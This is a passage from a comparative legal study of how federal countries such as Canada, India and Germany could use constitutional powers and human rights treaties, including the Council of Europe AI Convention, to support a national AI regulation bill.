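Canada's lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act shows how a national government can draft a law to fit its limited powers. The Act was part of Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, and would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce risks of harm and bias. But its main duties would have applied only to activities in the course of international or interprovincial trade. They would usually have covered a developer selling software across Canada, but might not have covered a small business using that software in one province. This helps to explain why a parliamentary witness thought that much AI use lay outside federal jurisdiction.

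The bill's stated purposes were to regulate trade and prohibit harmful conduct. Parliament could have claimed a broader trade power, which covers trade in general as well as trade across borders. Courts ask whether a law creates a general scheme under a regulator's supervision, whether it concerns trade as a whole rather than one industry, and whether the provinces could achieve the same thing together.

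Two Supreme Court opinions on securities law show how this works. In 2011 the Court advised that Parliament could not enact a complete national securities statute, because most of it covered the everyday regulation of contracts and dealers, a provincial matter. In 2018 it accepted a narrower draft aimed at risks to the whole financial system. Clause D resembles the 2018 draft if its purpose is to prevent failures with national consequences. Clause A looks more like the 2011 statute, at least where it regulates how hospitals and local employers use software. Ottawa could still apply clause A to banks, airlines and telecommunications companies, which it already regulates.

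The criminal law power of Canada's Parliament is broader than it sounds. It allows Parliament to prohibit conduct, with a penalty, for a purpose such as protecting health, safety or public order. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a statute that stopped companies from demanding genetic tests as a condition of a contract or service, although the federal government had argued that the statute was invalid. Parliament could probably use the same power to enact clause B, by making it an offence to pass off a machine as a person. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act also contained criminal offences, including one for knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm.

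Licensing is harder to fit under criminal law, although the Court has sometimes allowed it, as when it upheld the national licensing of gun owners in 2000. In 2010 it struck down much of a federal scheme for controlling fertility treatment, partly because several judges thought Parliament was regulating a beneficial medical practice rather than suppressing a danger. For clause D, the federal government would have to argue that a frontier model is more like a gun than like fertility treatment. Evidence that such models help people make weapons would support that argument, but the models' ordinary uses count against it.

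Parliament's third option is its power over matters of national concern. In 2021 six of nine judges upheld a national minimum price for carbon emissions under this power, because the subject was specific, one province's refusal to act could harm the others, and the provinces kept considerable freedom in how they met the minimum. Clause D could meet these conditions, since a dangerous model developed in Alberta could cause harm in Nova Scotia. It would be much harder to argue that one province's careless use of hiring software endangers another. A treaty might supply some evidence of national concern, but Parliament would still have to meet the same test.

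None of the three powers gives Ottawa general control over how provincial ministries use AI. The 2022 bill exempted federal institutions, and its focus on trade would have excluded most of what provincial ministries do. Ottawa could attach conditions to money for provincial health services, but it could not enact clause C directly. A future federal AI bill could safely include a licence for frontier developers, some criminal prohibitions and rules for cross-border sales, while leaving most local uses to the provinces.

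### India and Germany

India's Parliament has much broader powers. Entry 31 of its exclusive list covers telephones, broadcasting and "other like forms of communication", which should support clause B and any online service under clause A. Parliament also has the residual power. In a 1971 case about wealth tax, the Supreme Court suggested that judges need only ask whether a subject is on the state list; if it isn't, Parliament can legislate. Licensing frontier models is clearly not on that list, so Parliament could require it under that test.

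AI in state hospitals is a harder case because hospitals and public health are on the state list. The objection Pelletier raised in Canada, that using AI for a familiar activity doesn't make it a new subject, applies here too. But Indian courts look at a law's main subject and tolerate incidental effects on other subjects. In addition, labour and education are on the concurrent list, where national law normally prevails. Parliament could therefore enact nearly all of clause A.

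Clause C conflicts more directly with state powers over the police, local government and the state civil service. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 provides some precedent for it, since the Act places duties on state governments as well as companies. Article 256 of the constitution also requires states to comply with Parliament's laws when using their executive power. An AI law built around personal data would probably be valid, but it would be more open to challenge if it set rules for how the police assess every system, including those that use no personal data.

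Germany's federal parliament can regulate "economic affairs", which covers industry, commerce, banking and private insurance, but it must show that a national law is necessary for equivalent living conditions or for legal or economic unity. The Federal Constitutional Court has enforced this requirement seriously since 2002, and in 2015 it used it to strike down a national childcare allowance. An AI product law should pass, because sixteen sets of state technical requirements would obstruct a single market. Labour law is a separate federal subject without the necessity test, so a national law on hiring software would be even easier to justify.

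The Länder have strong claims over media, schools, most policing and their own administration. Their joint media agreement of 2020 already requires labels on some automated posts on social networks, so clause B would overlap with it. For clause C, federal law can regulate procedure when Land officials carry out federal statutes, but has much less control over their other work. The Federal Data Protection Act follows this division and applies to Land authorities only where the Land has no data protection law of its own and the authority is carrying out federal law or acting as a court. EU law, including the AI Act, now regulates many of the same matters under powers that the member states have given the Union.

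### Where a treaty could add power

Australia and Germany fit the expected pattern well, with a narrow gap in national power over commercial AI and a wide one over governments' own use of AI. The United States fits it less well, because *Condon* allows Congress to regulate some state activities directly. Canada has a substantial gap even for commercial AI, because so much of it involves local services, employment and contracts. Canada would therefore benefit most from a power to implement treaties in provincial fields, but its constitution doesn't provide one.

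The table gives the likely position under ordinary heads of power. No court in these countries has ruled on a national AI statute of this kind.

| | United States | Australia | Canada | India | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: private high-risk AI** | Yes | Mostly; misses some partnerships, individuals and unincorporated bodies | Partly; cross-border trade, federal industries and criminal prohibitions | Mostly; some doubt over hospitals | Mostly; national law must be necessary |
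| **B: telling people they are dealing with AI** | Yes | Nearly always | Probably, as a criminal prohibition | Yes | Mostly; Länder control much media law |
| **C: state agencies' own AI** | Mostly; weaker for systems built and used locally | Little, except for trading bodies | Almost none, except through funding conditions | Partly; strongest for personal data | Little, except when they carry out federal law |
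| **D: licences for frontier developers** | Yes, but Congress must pass a statute | Yes | Probably, if aimed at national risks | Yes | Yes, if necessary for economic unity |

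## What do existing human rights treaties require states to do about AI?

Most federations joined the main human rights treaties long before anyone proposed an AI statute. If those treaties already oblige a country to control AI, a central government that wants extra power to regulate it doesn't need to wait for a new treaty. However, the treaties predate modern AI, and their duties are broad. The expert committees that monitor them have given much more specific advice on algorithms, but that advice isn't binding.

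Courts in several countries look for precision in treaty duties. Australian judges ask whether a treaty is specific enough to direct what its parties must do, and in monist countries a vague article is unlikely to be self-executing. The duties can be sorted into three grades of precision. A low-precision duty sets an aim, such as respect for privacy, and leaves the means open. A medium-precision duty names a kind of measure, such as a law against discrimination by employers. A high-precision duty identifies who must do what, and for whom.

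### The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) binds Australia, Canada, India, Nigeria and the European federations. It also binds the United States, which attached reservations that limit its effect at home. Malaysia has not ratified it.

Article 2 imposes general duties on a country to "respect" the Covenant's rights, meaning its own officials may not violate them, and to "ensure" them to everyone within its territory and jurisdiction. If existing law does not give effect to these rights, the country must take steps to adopt laws or other measures that do. It must also provide an effective remedy for violations, even when an official was responsible.

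Article 17 protects people from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy, family, home and correspondence. A police force that scans faces in a shopping street raises an issue under this article. Article 26 requires the law to prohibit discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and religion, and to protect people from it effectively. Software that marks down women's job applications raises an issue here. Neither article specifies what an AI statute should contain. Article 17 imposes a duty of low precision, and the duty in Article 26 is of medium precision because it names a measure, a legal ban on discrimination.

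Article 50 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the most relevant to federations because it applies the Covenant to every part of a federal country, "without any limitations or exceptions". If an Australian state's police force uses AI in a way that violates Article 17, which protects privacy, Australia is responsible.

Article 2 of the Covenant requires a country to adopt the necessary laws "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so a state or provincial statute will do as well as a national one. Supporters of national power can argue that a country with such a duty must have a national legislature able to perform it, but the wording doesn't go that far. In the dispute over Ontario's school funding, for instance, the province could have cured the violation by itself. In 1984, Australia replaced its 1980 reservation on this point with a declaration that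 national, state and territory authorities would implement the Covenant within their respective constitutional powers.

### How the duties reach private companies

Clause A of the example bill applies to private developers and deployers, but the Covenant binds governments. The UN Human Rights Committee has linked governments' obligations to private conduct through general comments, its published interpretations of the Covenant. The most important is *General Comment No. 31* (2004).

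The committee accepted that the Covenant doesn't bind private parties directly as a matter of international law, so a rejected job applicant has no claim under it against the employer. But a government fully performs its duty to ensure rights only if it also protects people from private violations. It can breach the Covenant by taking too little care to prevent, investigate, punish or remedy such violations. The committee named work and housing as fields in which Article 26 requires protection from discrimination.

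The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988), on privacy, says that the law must regulate the gathering and holding of personal information on computers, by private bodies as well as public ones. People should be able to find out what data about them is stored in automatic files, and for what purposes, and to have errors corrected. These duties are fairly precise, and they apply to much of the data that AI systems use. But the comment deals with stored records and doesn't discuss what a computer might infer from accurate ones.

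Suppose hiring software rejects a disproportionate number of applicants from one ethnic group. The country needs a law against such discrimination and a tribunal or similar body to enforce it. It's less clear that the country needs clause A, which would require the employer and the developer to test the software first. A government could argue that a remedy after the event is worth little here, because a rejected applicant can't see how the software treated everyone else. An opponent could answer that the legislature might instead make employers keep records, or make them prove that their software is fair once an applicant shows a suspicious pattern.

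Both positions have some merit, and the Covenant doesn't settle the disagreement. Testing is a reasonable way to perform the duty, but there are other ways. Each country's constitution determines whether a reasonable way is enough to support a national law.

### Committee advice that mentions AI

The most detailed advice comes from the committee that monitors the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination. The treaty, adopted in 1965, requires parties to make sure that national and local authorities don't discriminate, and to end racial discrimination by private persons and organisations. In November 2020 the committee adopted General Recommendation 36, on racial profiling by the police. *Introductory Note to General Recommendation No. 36 (2020)* (Moeckli, 2020) describes it as the first document from an international human rights body to deal thoroughly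 with algorithmic profiling in law enforcement.

The committee warned that biased data can lead a system to repeat past discrimination, and that people may find the result harder to detect and contest than a human decision. It recommended that governments:

- define the purpose of a profiling system, and the safeguards on it, before the police buy or use it;
- consider a supervised pilot before introducing face recognition nationally;
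- assess the effects on human rights before and during use;
- disclose that the police use such systems, and let researchers examine the code;
- give independent bodies the job of monitoring AI in the public sector;
- set up an independent body to receive complaints of racial profiling.

This is close to clause C, which would make state agencies assess their AI systems and hear complaints. But most of the advice concerns law enforcement, so it is much less useful for a state school's marking software. It is also weaker on companies. Governments should regulate businesses that develop and use algorithms, but should only "encourage" police suppliers to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of identifying, preventing and reporting harm.

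The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child covered a wider range of technology in its *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*, for which it consulted 709 children in 28 countries. Its definition of the digital environment includes AI, automated systems and algorithms. The Committee noted that automated decisions can discriminate when they rely on biased, partial or unfairly obtained data about a child.

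The children's committee called on governments to mandate child rights impact assessments for legislation, budgets and administrative decisions about the digital environment. It also asked them to require due diligence from businesses, including published assessments. That supports clause A for a homework app or a companion chatbot popular with teenagers, but not for software that screens adults for mortgages. The committee also asked each country to name a body to coordinate policy between its levels of government. A federation could do that by agreement, without transferring power to the federal government. The United States is the only country that has not ratified the underlying convention.

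More recent UN texts have added little that a court could treat as a treaty duty. In November 2025 the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted General Comment 27 on the environment and sustainable development. Surasky (2025), in *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, criticised the committee for omitting AI from the comment.

The office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights went much further in a 2026 report. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report covers governments' duties from the design of an AI system to its operation and calls for systematic due diligence, especially in high-risk public and military uses. But the office is not a treaty committee, so a government that relied on the report in court would still have to point to a treaty that imposes the duty.

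### The legal weight of committee comments

Committee comments have some legal weight but are not law. Under Article 40 of the Covenant, the Human Rights Committee may send governments "such general comments as it may consider appropriate", and governments may reply with observations. The parties elect the committee's eighteen expert members, who serve in a personal capacity. No article obliges a country to accept the committee's interpretation. In the 1990s the United States, Britain and France all formally disputed its comment on reservations.

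The International Court of Justice has respected committee interpretations but has not always followed them. In 2010, in a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it said it should give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's reading of the Covenant. In 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, it rejected the racial discrimination committee's view that the ban on discrimination by "national origin" could cover differences based on current nationality. The court started from the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words.

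Moeckli calls the racial discrimination committee's recommendations authoritative but not legally binding, and notes that national courts have occasionally invoked them, for example in cases from Israel and Botswana. He thinks the committee's General Recommendation 36 defines racial profiling too broadly, because the definition would cover police who look for a suspect of a particular skin colour after a witness has described one. A national statute that copied this definition would be hard to defend as something the treaty requires.

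A comment is therefore most useful where it spells out something already in the treaty. The treaty forbids public authorities to discriminate by race, so a court could easily accept that a police force must check whether its software discriminates. The court would find it much harder to derive from the same words a right for outside researchers to inspect the source code.

### Disability and data protection

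Two other treaties contain fairly precise duties in their own text. The first is the 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 4 requires parties to take all appropriate measures to eliminate disability discrimination "by any person, organization or private enterprise", so the duty to control private conduct doesn't depend on a committee's interpretation. Article 4 also repeats the Covenant's rule on federal states almost word for word.

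Article 27 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities applies the ban on disability discrimination to recruitment and hiring. If interview software gives a low score to an applicant with a stammer, the country must have a law that holds the employer responsible, and the applicant may be entitled to a different kind of assessment. Article 9 requires states to set accessibility standards for services open to the public and to promote accessible information technology from an early stage of design. These articles are good support for the part of clause A that protects disabled people, though the convention doesn't specify a test before first use. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

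Convention 108+ is the 2018 update of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. Article 9 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless their views are taken into account. They can also ask for the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them. Article 10 requires organisations to examine how data processing is likely to affect people's rights before they start it, and to design it to reduce the risk to those rights.

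Article 10 is the closest match to clause A in any of these treaties, because it requires an assessment before use and covers private companies. But it covers only personal data, so it wouldn't apply to software that controls a chemical plant. The word "solely" also restricts Article 9, much as "exclusively" restricts Quebec's privacy act.

Convention 108+ was also not yet in force in 2025, when it was still a few short of the 38 ratifications it needed. Germany, Austria and Switzerland have ratified it, but Australia, Canada, India and the United States haven't joined the 1981 treaty it amends. That treaty is open to countries outside the Council of Europe, so they could ask to join, as Uruguay, Mexico and Argentina have done.

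### The 2026 convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, No. 193, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty contains express duties on automated management and concerns people who find work through digital labour platforms, such as taxi drivers, couriers and people who label data online. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists Australia among the countries in favour, the United States and New Zealand among those against, and Britain among those that abstained.

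The convention probably contains the most specific AI duties in any labour treaty. Governments must require platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or produce decisions about their work, and about how these systems affect their working conditions or access to work. Workers can ask for a written explanation when a system makes a significant decision against them. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* adds that they can also ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement" for matters such as non-payment, suspension, deactivation or dismissal.

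That last phrase is open to interpretation. A government might accept an employee glancing at the file and confirming the computer's decision, while a trade union would want someone with the authority and time to reverse it. The ILO had planned to adopt a non-binding recommendation with more detail on implementation, but Human Rights Watch reports that the delegates ran out of time to finish it.

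The convention also leaves out most workers under automated management. It would give rights to a courier whose app suspends her, but not to a warehouse employee whose employer disciplines him on the advice of similar software. A 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries, cited by Wolters Kluwer, found that 90 per cent of those in the United States worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool. The average for the European countries in the survey was 79 per cent.

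The same article argues that the convention could serve as a benchmark for other workplaces because the imbalance of power is similar. This is a good reason for a legislature that already has power over employment to extend the rules, but it only weakly supports the claim that a national law covering every employer implements a treaty about platforms.

A vote at the ILO's conference doesn't bind countries to a convention, and none appears to have ratified this one yet. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one is unlikely to bind any country before mid-2027. The ILO's constitution also requires less of federations than Article 50 of the Covenant does. If a federal government considers a convention more suitable for action by its states or provinces, it must refer the text to them within eighteen months, but it need not legislate in their place.

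### Which clauses these duties support

The treaties that bind the most federations are mostly imprecise, and the more precise texts either aren't binding or apply to few countries and situations.

| Source of the duty | What it asks of governments | Precision | Binding? | Clauses it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covenant, Articles 2, 17 and 26** | Protect privacy and equality; provide remedies | Low to medium | Yes | A and C, in general terms |
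| **General Comments 16 and 31** | Regulate personal data on computers; act against private violations | Medium | No | A and C |
| **General Recommendation 36** | Assess and monitor police AI; hear complaints | High | No | C; A for companies that supply the police |
| **General Comment 25** | Require child rights impact assessments | Medium to high | No | A and C, where children are affected |
| **Disability convention** | End discrimination by public and private bodies; set accessibility standards | Medium | Yes | A and C, for disabled people |
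| **Convention 108+** | Make organisations examine risks before processing data; give people reasons and a hearing | High | Only its parties, once in force | A and C, for personal data; B slightly |
| **ILO Convention 193** | Make platforms inform workers, explain decisions and review some of them | High | Only countries that ratify, once in force | Small parts of A and B |

Clause C has the best support. Human rights treaties deal mainly with how governments treat people, and General Comment 31 confirms that national, regional and local authorities can all put the country in breach. The committee also wanted independent and impartial bodies to investigate alleged violations, which supports the clause's complaints procedure. Ordinary national powers in Australia, Canada and Germany are weakest on this clause, so a treaty could make the most difference here. But the binding texts don't require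 an agency to assess every AI system it uses, such as a program for scheduling city buses, which is unlikely to threaten anyone's privacy or equality.

The treaties give Clause A solid but partial support. A central government could defend the clause most easily by tying the tests to particular rights, for example by requiring employers to check hiring software for discrimination by race, sex or disability. A general duty to test for every kind of danger goes beyond what most of these treaties require.

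Clause B has surprisingly little support in the treaties, given how little it asks of companies. The data protection and labour treaties entitle people to information about how organisations use their data or make decisions about them, but that is different from a right to know that they are talking to a machine. If a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer the opening hours and collects no personal data, none of these treaties clearly requires the restaurant to disclose that the customer is talking to a chatbot.

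Clause E has almost no basis in existing human rights treaties. Article 5 of the Covenant forbids governments from cutting back rights in their existing law on the pretext that the Covenant protects them less, and the ILO's constitution preserves laws that are more favourable to workers. Both provisions treat treaty protections as a minimum, so they don't support a clause that would set a maximum.

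The best argument for clause D, the licence for developers of the most capable models, starts from the right to life in Article 6. In a 2018 comment on that article, the Human Rights Committee said governments must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private persons and companies. Given good evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a government could argue that releasing the model is such a threat.

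But the duty would be to take reasonable measures, and requiring a licence is only one such measure. A government could instead require security precautions, make developers report incidents or punish reckless release. The other treaties provide even less support for clause D, because their duties depend on what an organisation does to a person, such as refusing a job or misusing data, while clause D would apply because of what a model can do, before anyone has used it on anybody. However, clause D is also the clause for which most central governments least need a treaty, because their ordinary powers probably cover it already.

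## What does the first AI treaty require of federal states?

The Council of Europe's AI Convention covers several subjects that the older human rights treaties leave out, including testing AI systems before first use and telling people that they are talking to a machine, the subjects of clauses A and B of the example bill. Like clause C, it applies to the AI systems of state and provincial agencies. But it isn't in force, and it softens many of its duties, lets each country decide how to cover private companies, and allows federations to limit what they promise.

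The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its members drafted the Convention with the EU and eleven non-member states, including Australia, Canada and the United States. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) describes how a preparatory committee compared an ordinary convention, which would contain concrete obligations and individual rights, to a framework convention of broad principles. The committee saw three reasons for a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, more countries would agree to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

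### One ratification out of five

The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

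In late October the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, the EU's. The Convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. If that came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Britain and Norway have signed the Convention but not ratified it, and France doesn't appear on the list of signatories. Some websites give a different account. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, announced that the Convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force that November, and named Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified.

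Of the federations, Canada, Switzerland, the United States and Bosnia and Herzegovina have signed the treaty. Australia helped to negotiate it but hasn't signed, and neither Germany nor Austria has signed separately from the EU. India, Malaysia and Nigeria took no part in the negotiations. They can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

The United States signed the AI Convention in September 2024. At the time, a senior Biden administration official spoke of the "significant added value" of the Council of Europe's work on AI, as Proto Thema's *Financial Times USA UK and EU to sign agreement on AI standards* (2024) reported. The Council of Europe still lists the country as a signatory. A later government can disown a signature, as the United States did in 2002 when it told the United Nations it would not join the International Criminal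 Court. It has made no such announcement about the AI Convention, but that doesn't show the Trump administration supports the treaty.

### A duty to act, but not necessarily to legislate

Article 1 of the AI Convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". Parties must also grade these measures by the severity and likelihood of harm. For example, a country could strictly regulate software that decides asylum claims and leave a music recommender unregulated.

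The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) is the best evidence of what the drafters meant, though it isn't an authoritative interpretation. The drafters chose the words "adopt or maintain" so that a country could rely on laws it already had. New measures can include statutes, court decisions, industry agreements and guidance with no legal force. The drafters intended the treaty to apply countries' existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new ones.

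An opponent of a national AI statute could argue that the country may already be complying without one if state laws on privacy and discrimination cover AI. A supporter would have to identify a gap in those laws, such as the absence of any duty to test hiring software before an employer uses it. Under the explanatory report, governments are expected to check that their existing rules are "sufficient and effective" for AI, which gives the supporter some help.

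### Public authorities and private companies

Article 3 sets different rules for government and business. Every party must apply the Convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private contractors acting for them. The drafters understood "public authority" to include regional, provincial and municipal bodies. The duty therefore covers the AI activities of a state police force and of a company that runs a benefits system for a province.

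For the rest of the private sector, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the main principles and duties, to private companies, or take "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or even voluntary. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Stoyanova found that the drafters had lowered the level of protection during the negotiations, notably by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly.

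Norway and the EU chose to apply the chapters, with the EU doing so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no declaration by Canada, Switzerland or the United States. All three can still make one when they ratify.

This choice matters a great deal for clause A, which places duties on private developers and deployers. A government that has promised to apply Chapter V to companies can point to a fairly specific duty to manage the risks of their AI systems. If it has promised other measures instead, it could comply by negotiating a voluntary code, and would find it harder to show that the treaty requires a statute.

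A party may also amend its declaration at any time. A government could ratify with the weaker option and switch to the stronger one later by notifying the Council of Europe. In a federation where the national legislature can pass laws to implement treaties, that notice might widen the legislature's power without a new treaty. A state challenging the resulting law could object that ministers had expanded national power by their own decision. The central government could reply that countries take on all treaty duties voluntarily, and that Article 3 makes the declaration part of the agreement with the other parties.

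### Security, research and defence

The Convention does not cover national defence. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The Convention applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

The research exemption matters more for the example bill. The Convention doesn't apply to research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a frontier model in its own data centre and tests it internally would usually be exempt. The drafters intended the Convention to also cover the model's design and development if the company later releases it, but by then it is too late to require a licence for training.

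### Matching the articles to the example bill

The Convention combines firm verbs such as "shall ensure" with weaker ones such as "shall seek to ensure", and often adds "as appropriate". These qualifications affect how much of a national law the treaty could support.

| Article | What parties must do | Main qualification | Clauses it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | Have requirements on transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content | "Adequate" and "tailored to the specific contexts and risks" | A, B and C |
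| **14** | Document important systems, give people enough information to contest decisions, and let them complain | Covers systems that could "significantly affect human rights"; remedies depend on existing international duties | A and C |
| **15(1)** | Ensure procedural safeguards for people whose rights AI significantly affects | Follows existing international and domestic law | A and C |
| **15(2)** | Notify people that they are dealing with AI | "Seek to ensure" and "as appropriate for the context" | B |
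| **16(1) to (3)** | Identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks; require testing before first use | Testing only "where appropriate" | A and C |
| **16(4)** | Consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium | Each party judges which uses are unacceptable | D, very weakly |
| **26** | Set up or designate independent oversight with enough powers, expertise and resources | Parties may use existing bodies | A and C |

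Article 16 matches clause A more closely than anything in the older treaties that bind most federations. It refers to testing before first use and after significant changes, and it isn't limited to personal data. According to the explanatory report, a government could sort AI systems into risk categories itself, make companies assess their own systems, or do both. But the article concerns risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while clause A includes safety more generally. A central government would therefore have trouble using the Convention to justify tests that only protect factory equipment from damage.

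Article 15 supports Clause B directly but weakly, because it only requires a party to try to have people notified that they are interacting with AI. The drafters gave chatbots on government websites as a likely example. They didn't think notice was necessary where the use of AI is obvious, or where notice would defeat the purpose of using it, as in some police operations. The restaurant chatbot that only gives opening hours may fall outside the treaty, because the Convention covers only activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A national rule for every chatbot would go further than the treaty.

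The Convention supports clause C best. Every party must apply it to public authorities and can't substitute other measures, and Article 14 requires "an effective possibility" for the people affected to complain to the competent authorities. The main restriction is that Articles 14 and 15 cover only systems that "significantly" affect rights. Each party decides which systems do, and a program that schedules city buses probably doesn't. Article 26 also doesn't require a single national regulator. A federation could designate a separate body in each state, provided that these bodies were independent and well resourced and cooperated where practicable.

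The Convention offers almost no support for the licence in clause D. Its research exemption excludes much of the activity that the licence would control. Article 16(4) requires governments only to consider a ban or other measures for certain uses of AI, whereas clause D would apply to developers based on what their models can do.

### The federal clause

Article 33 allows a federation to make a reservation that limits its obligations to those consistent with the "fundamental principles" governing relations between its central government and its constituent states. It must do so in writing when it signs or ratifies. Article 34 forbids every other reservation, so a country can't join and opt out of the rules on complaints, for example. No federation has made an Article 33 reservation so far, but those that have signed can still do so when they ratify.

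A federation that uses the clause must still apply the Convention to its central government. Where a provision falls within the jurisdiction of constituent states and the constitution doesn't oblige them to legislate, the central government must inform them of the provision "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

If Canada ratified with this reservation, Ottawa would have to make sure that federal departments assessed their AI systems. For Ontario's health ministry, Ottawa would only have to send the relevant articles to the provincial government and recommend them. If Ontario did nothing, Canada would not breach the Convention. Without the reservation, Canada would be responsible for Ontario's inaction, as it was for Ontario's school funding under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

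According to paragraphs 162 to 165 of the explanatory report, the drafters wanted as many countries as possible to join. They accepted that some central governments lack the constitutional power to carry out the whole treaty and may be unable to require their states to adopt the necessary measures. But any difference in coverage must rest on the constitution or on other fundamental principles and practices about the division of powers. A central government that has the power to regulate but prefers not to use it therefore can't rely on the clause. The United States could plausibly invoke it for some uses of AI by state agencies, but not for hiring software that companies sell across the country, which Congress can already regulate.

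The wording doesn't make clear what it means for the Convention to "apply to the central government". On a narrow reading, this covers only the AI that national agencies use. On a broader reading, it covers every subject on which the national legislature can act. The broader reading fits the explanatory report better because the report ties the exception to the division of powers.

The second paragraph of Article 33 probably describes what a federation must do after making the reservation, though it doesn't mention the reservation. A federation that hadn't made one might argue that it too need only inform and encourage its states, but the reservation would then have very little purpose.

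### How older treaties handle federations

The drafters cited earlier federal clauses as precedents, including those in the Refugee Convention of 1951, the World Heritage Convention of 1972 and the Cybercrime Convention of 2001. These clauses treat matters under state control similarly, but they differ in how a federation comes to benefit from them and in the obligations it still has.

| Treaty | How the clause takes effect | What the central government owes | Matters under state control |
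|---|---|---|---|
| **Refugee Convention, Article 41** | Automatically | The same as a non-federal country, within national legislative power | Recommend the articles to the states; describe their law and practice if another party asks |
| **World Heritage Convention, Article 34** | Automatically | The same as a non-federal country, within national legislative power | Inform the states and recommend adoption |
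| **Cybercrime Convention, Article 41** | By reservation, for the chapter on domestic law | Broad and effective law enforcement; full ability to cooperate with other countries | Inform the states and encourage action |
| **AI Convention, Article 33** | By reservation, for the whole treaty | The Convention must apply to the central government | Inform the states and encourage action |

Much of Article 33's wording comes from the Cybercrime Convention, but Article 33 omits an important safeguard. Under the older treaty, a federation that makes a reservation may not use it to exclude or substantially reduce its duties to enact the required measures. The United States made such a reservation when it ratified in 2006. This had little practical effect because federal criminal law already covered most computer crime, except for largely local matters such as an attack on a computer with no outside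 connection.

The AI Convention sets no equivalent minimum. A federation whose states run most hospitals, schools and police forces could ratify it and, for a large share of public-sector AI, only encourage its states to comply. Article 50 of the 1966 Covenant makes no such allowance for federations.

### Would using the clause weaken a claim to national power?

A central government that makes the reservation tells other countries that it will regulate only within its existing powers. If it later enacts clause C and defends the clause as required by the Convention, a state can answer that the Convention required the central government only to inform the states and encourage them to act.

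This argument works best where the constitution clearly keeps treaties from enlarging national power. Elsewhere it risks being circular, because the reservation refers to the constitution's division of powers, which in some federations includes a national power to carry out treaties. If the national legislature can already enact clause C under that power, the reservation excludes nothing. Australia's High Court took a similar view of the World Heritage clause in the *Tasmanian Dam* case of 1983.

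The reservation limits what a country must do but doesn't forbid it to do more. A national law on state agencies' use of AI would still advance the Convention's aims. Whether that gives the law a constitutional basis depends on whether courts uphold only laws that the treaty requires or also those that reasonably serve its purpose.

A government that wants more power over AI therefore has a reason to ratify without the reservation. But it would then be responsible to other countries for every state that fails to act, including in fields where its courts may later decide that it can't legislate. A government might avoid part of this problem by limiting the reservation to the states' internal use of AI and accepting full obligations for private companies, though Article 33 doesn't specify whether a federation may reserve only part of what the clause allows.

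### What a treaty on advanced AI would need

The Convention's preamble anticipates "further instruments" on specific issues, so its parties could later add a protocol on frontier models. Other governments could also negotiate a separate treaty. In either case, the text would have to do several things to support clause D:

- apply to development and internal use, before a company releases the model;
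- identify the models it covers, for example by computing power or by dangerous capabilities, and provide a way to update the test;
- oblige each party to forbid private companies from training or releasing such models without a national licence;
- leave no option of voluntary measures, and no general right for federations to leave licensing to their states.

Older treaties have imposed comparable duties. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires its parties to license private drug manufacturers. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each party to pass criminal laws that bind people and companies on its territory and to designate a national authority. A treaty that required AI licences in similarly direct words would give a central government a much better argument for national regulation than one that required parties to "address risks".

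Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, have published a draft that would go beyond licensing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. California's frontier law starts at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's upper limit.

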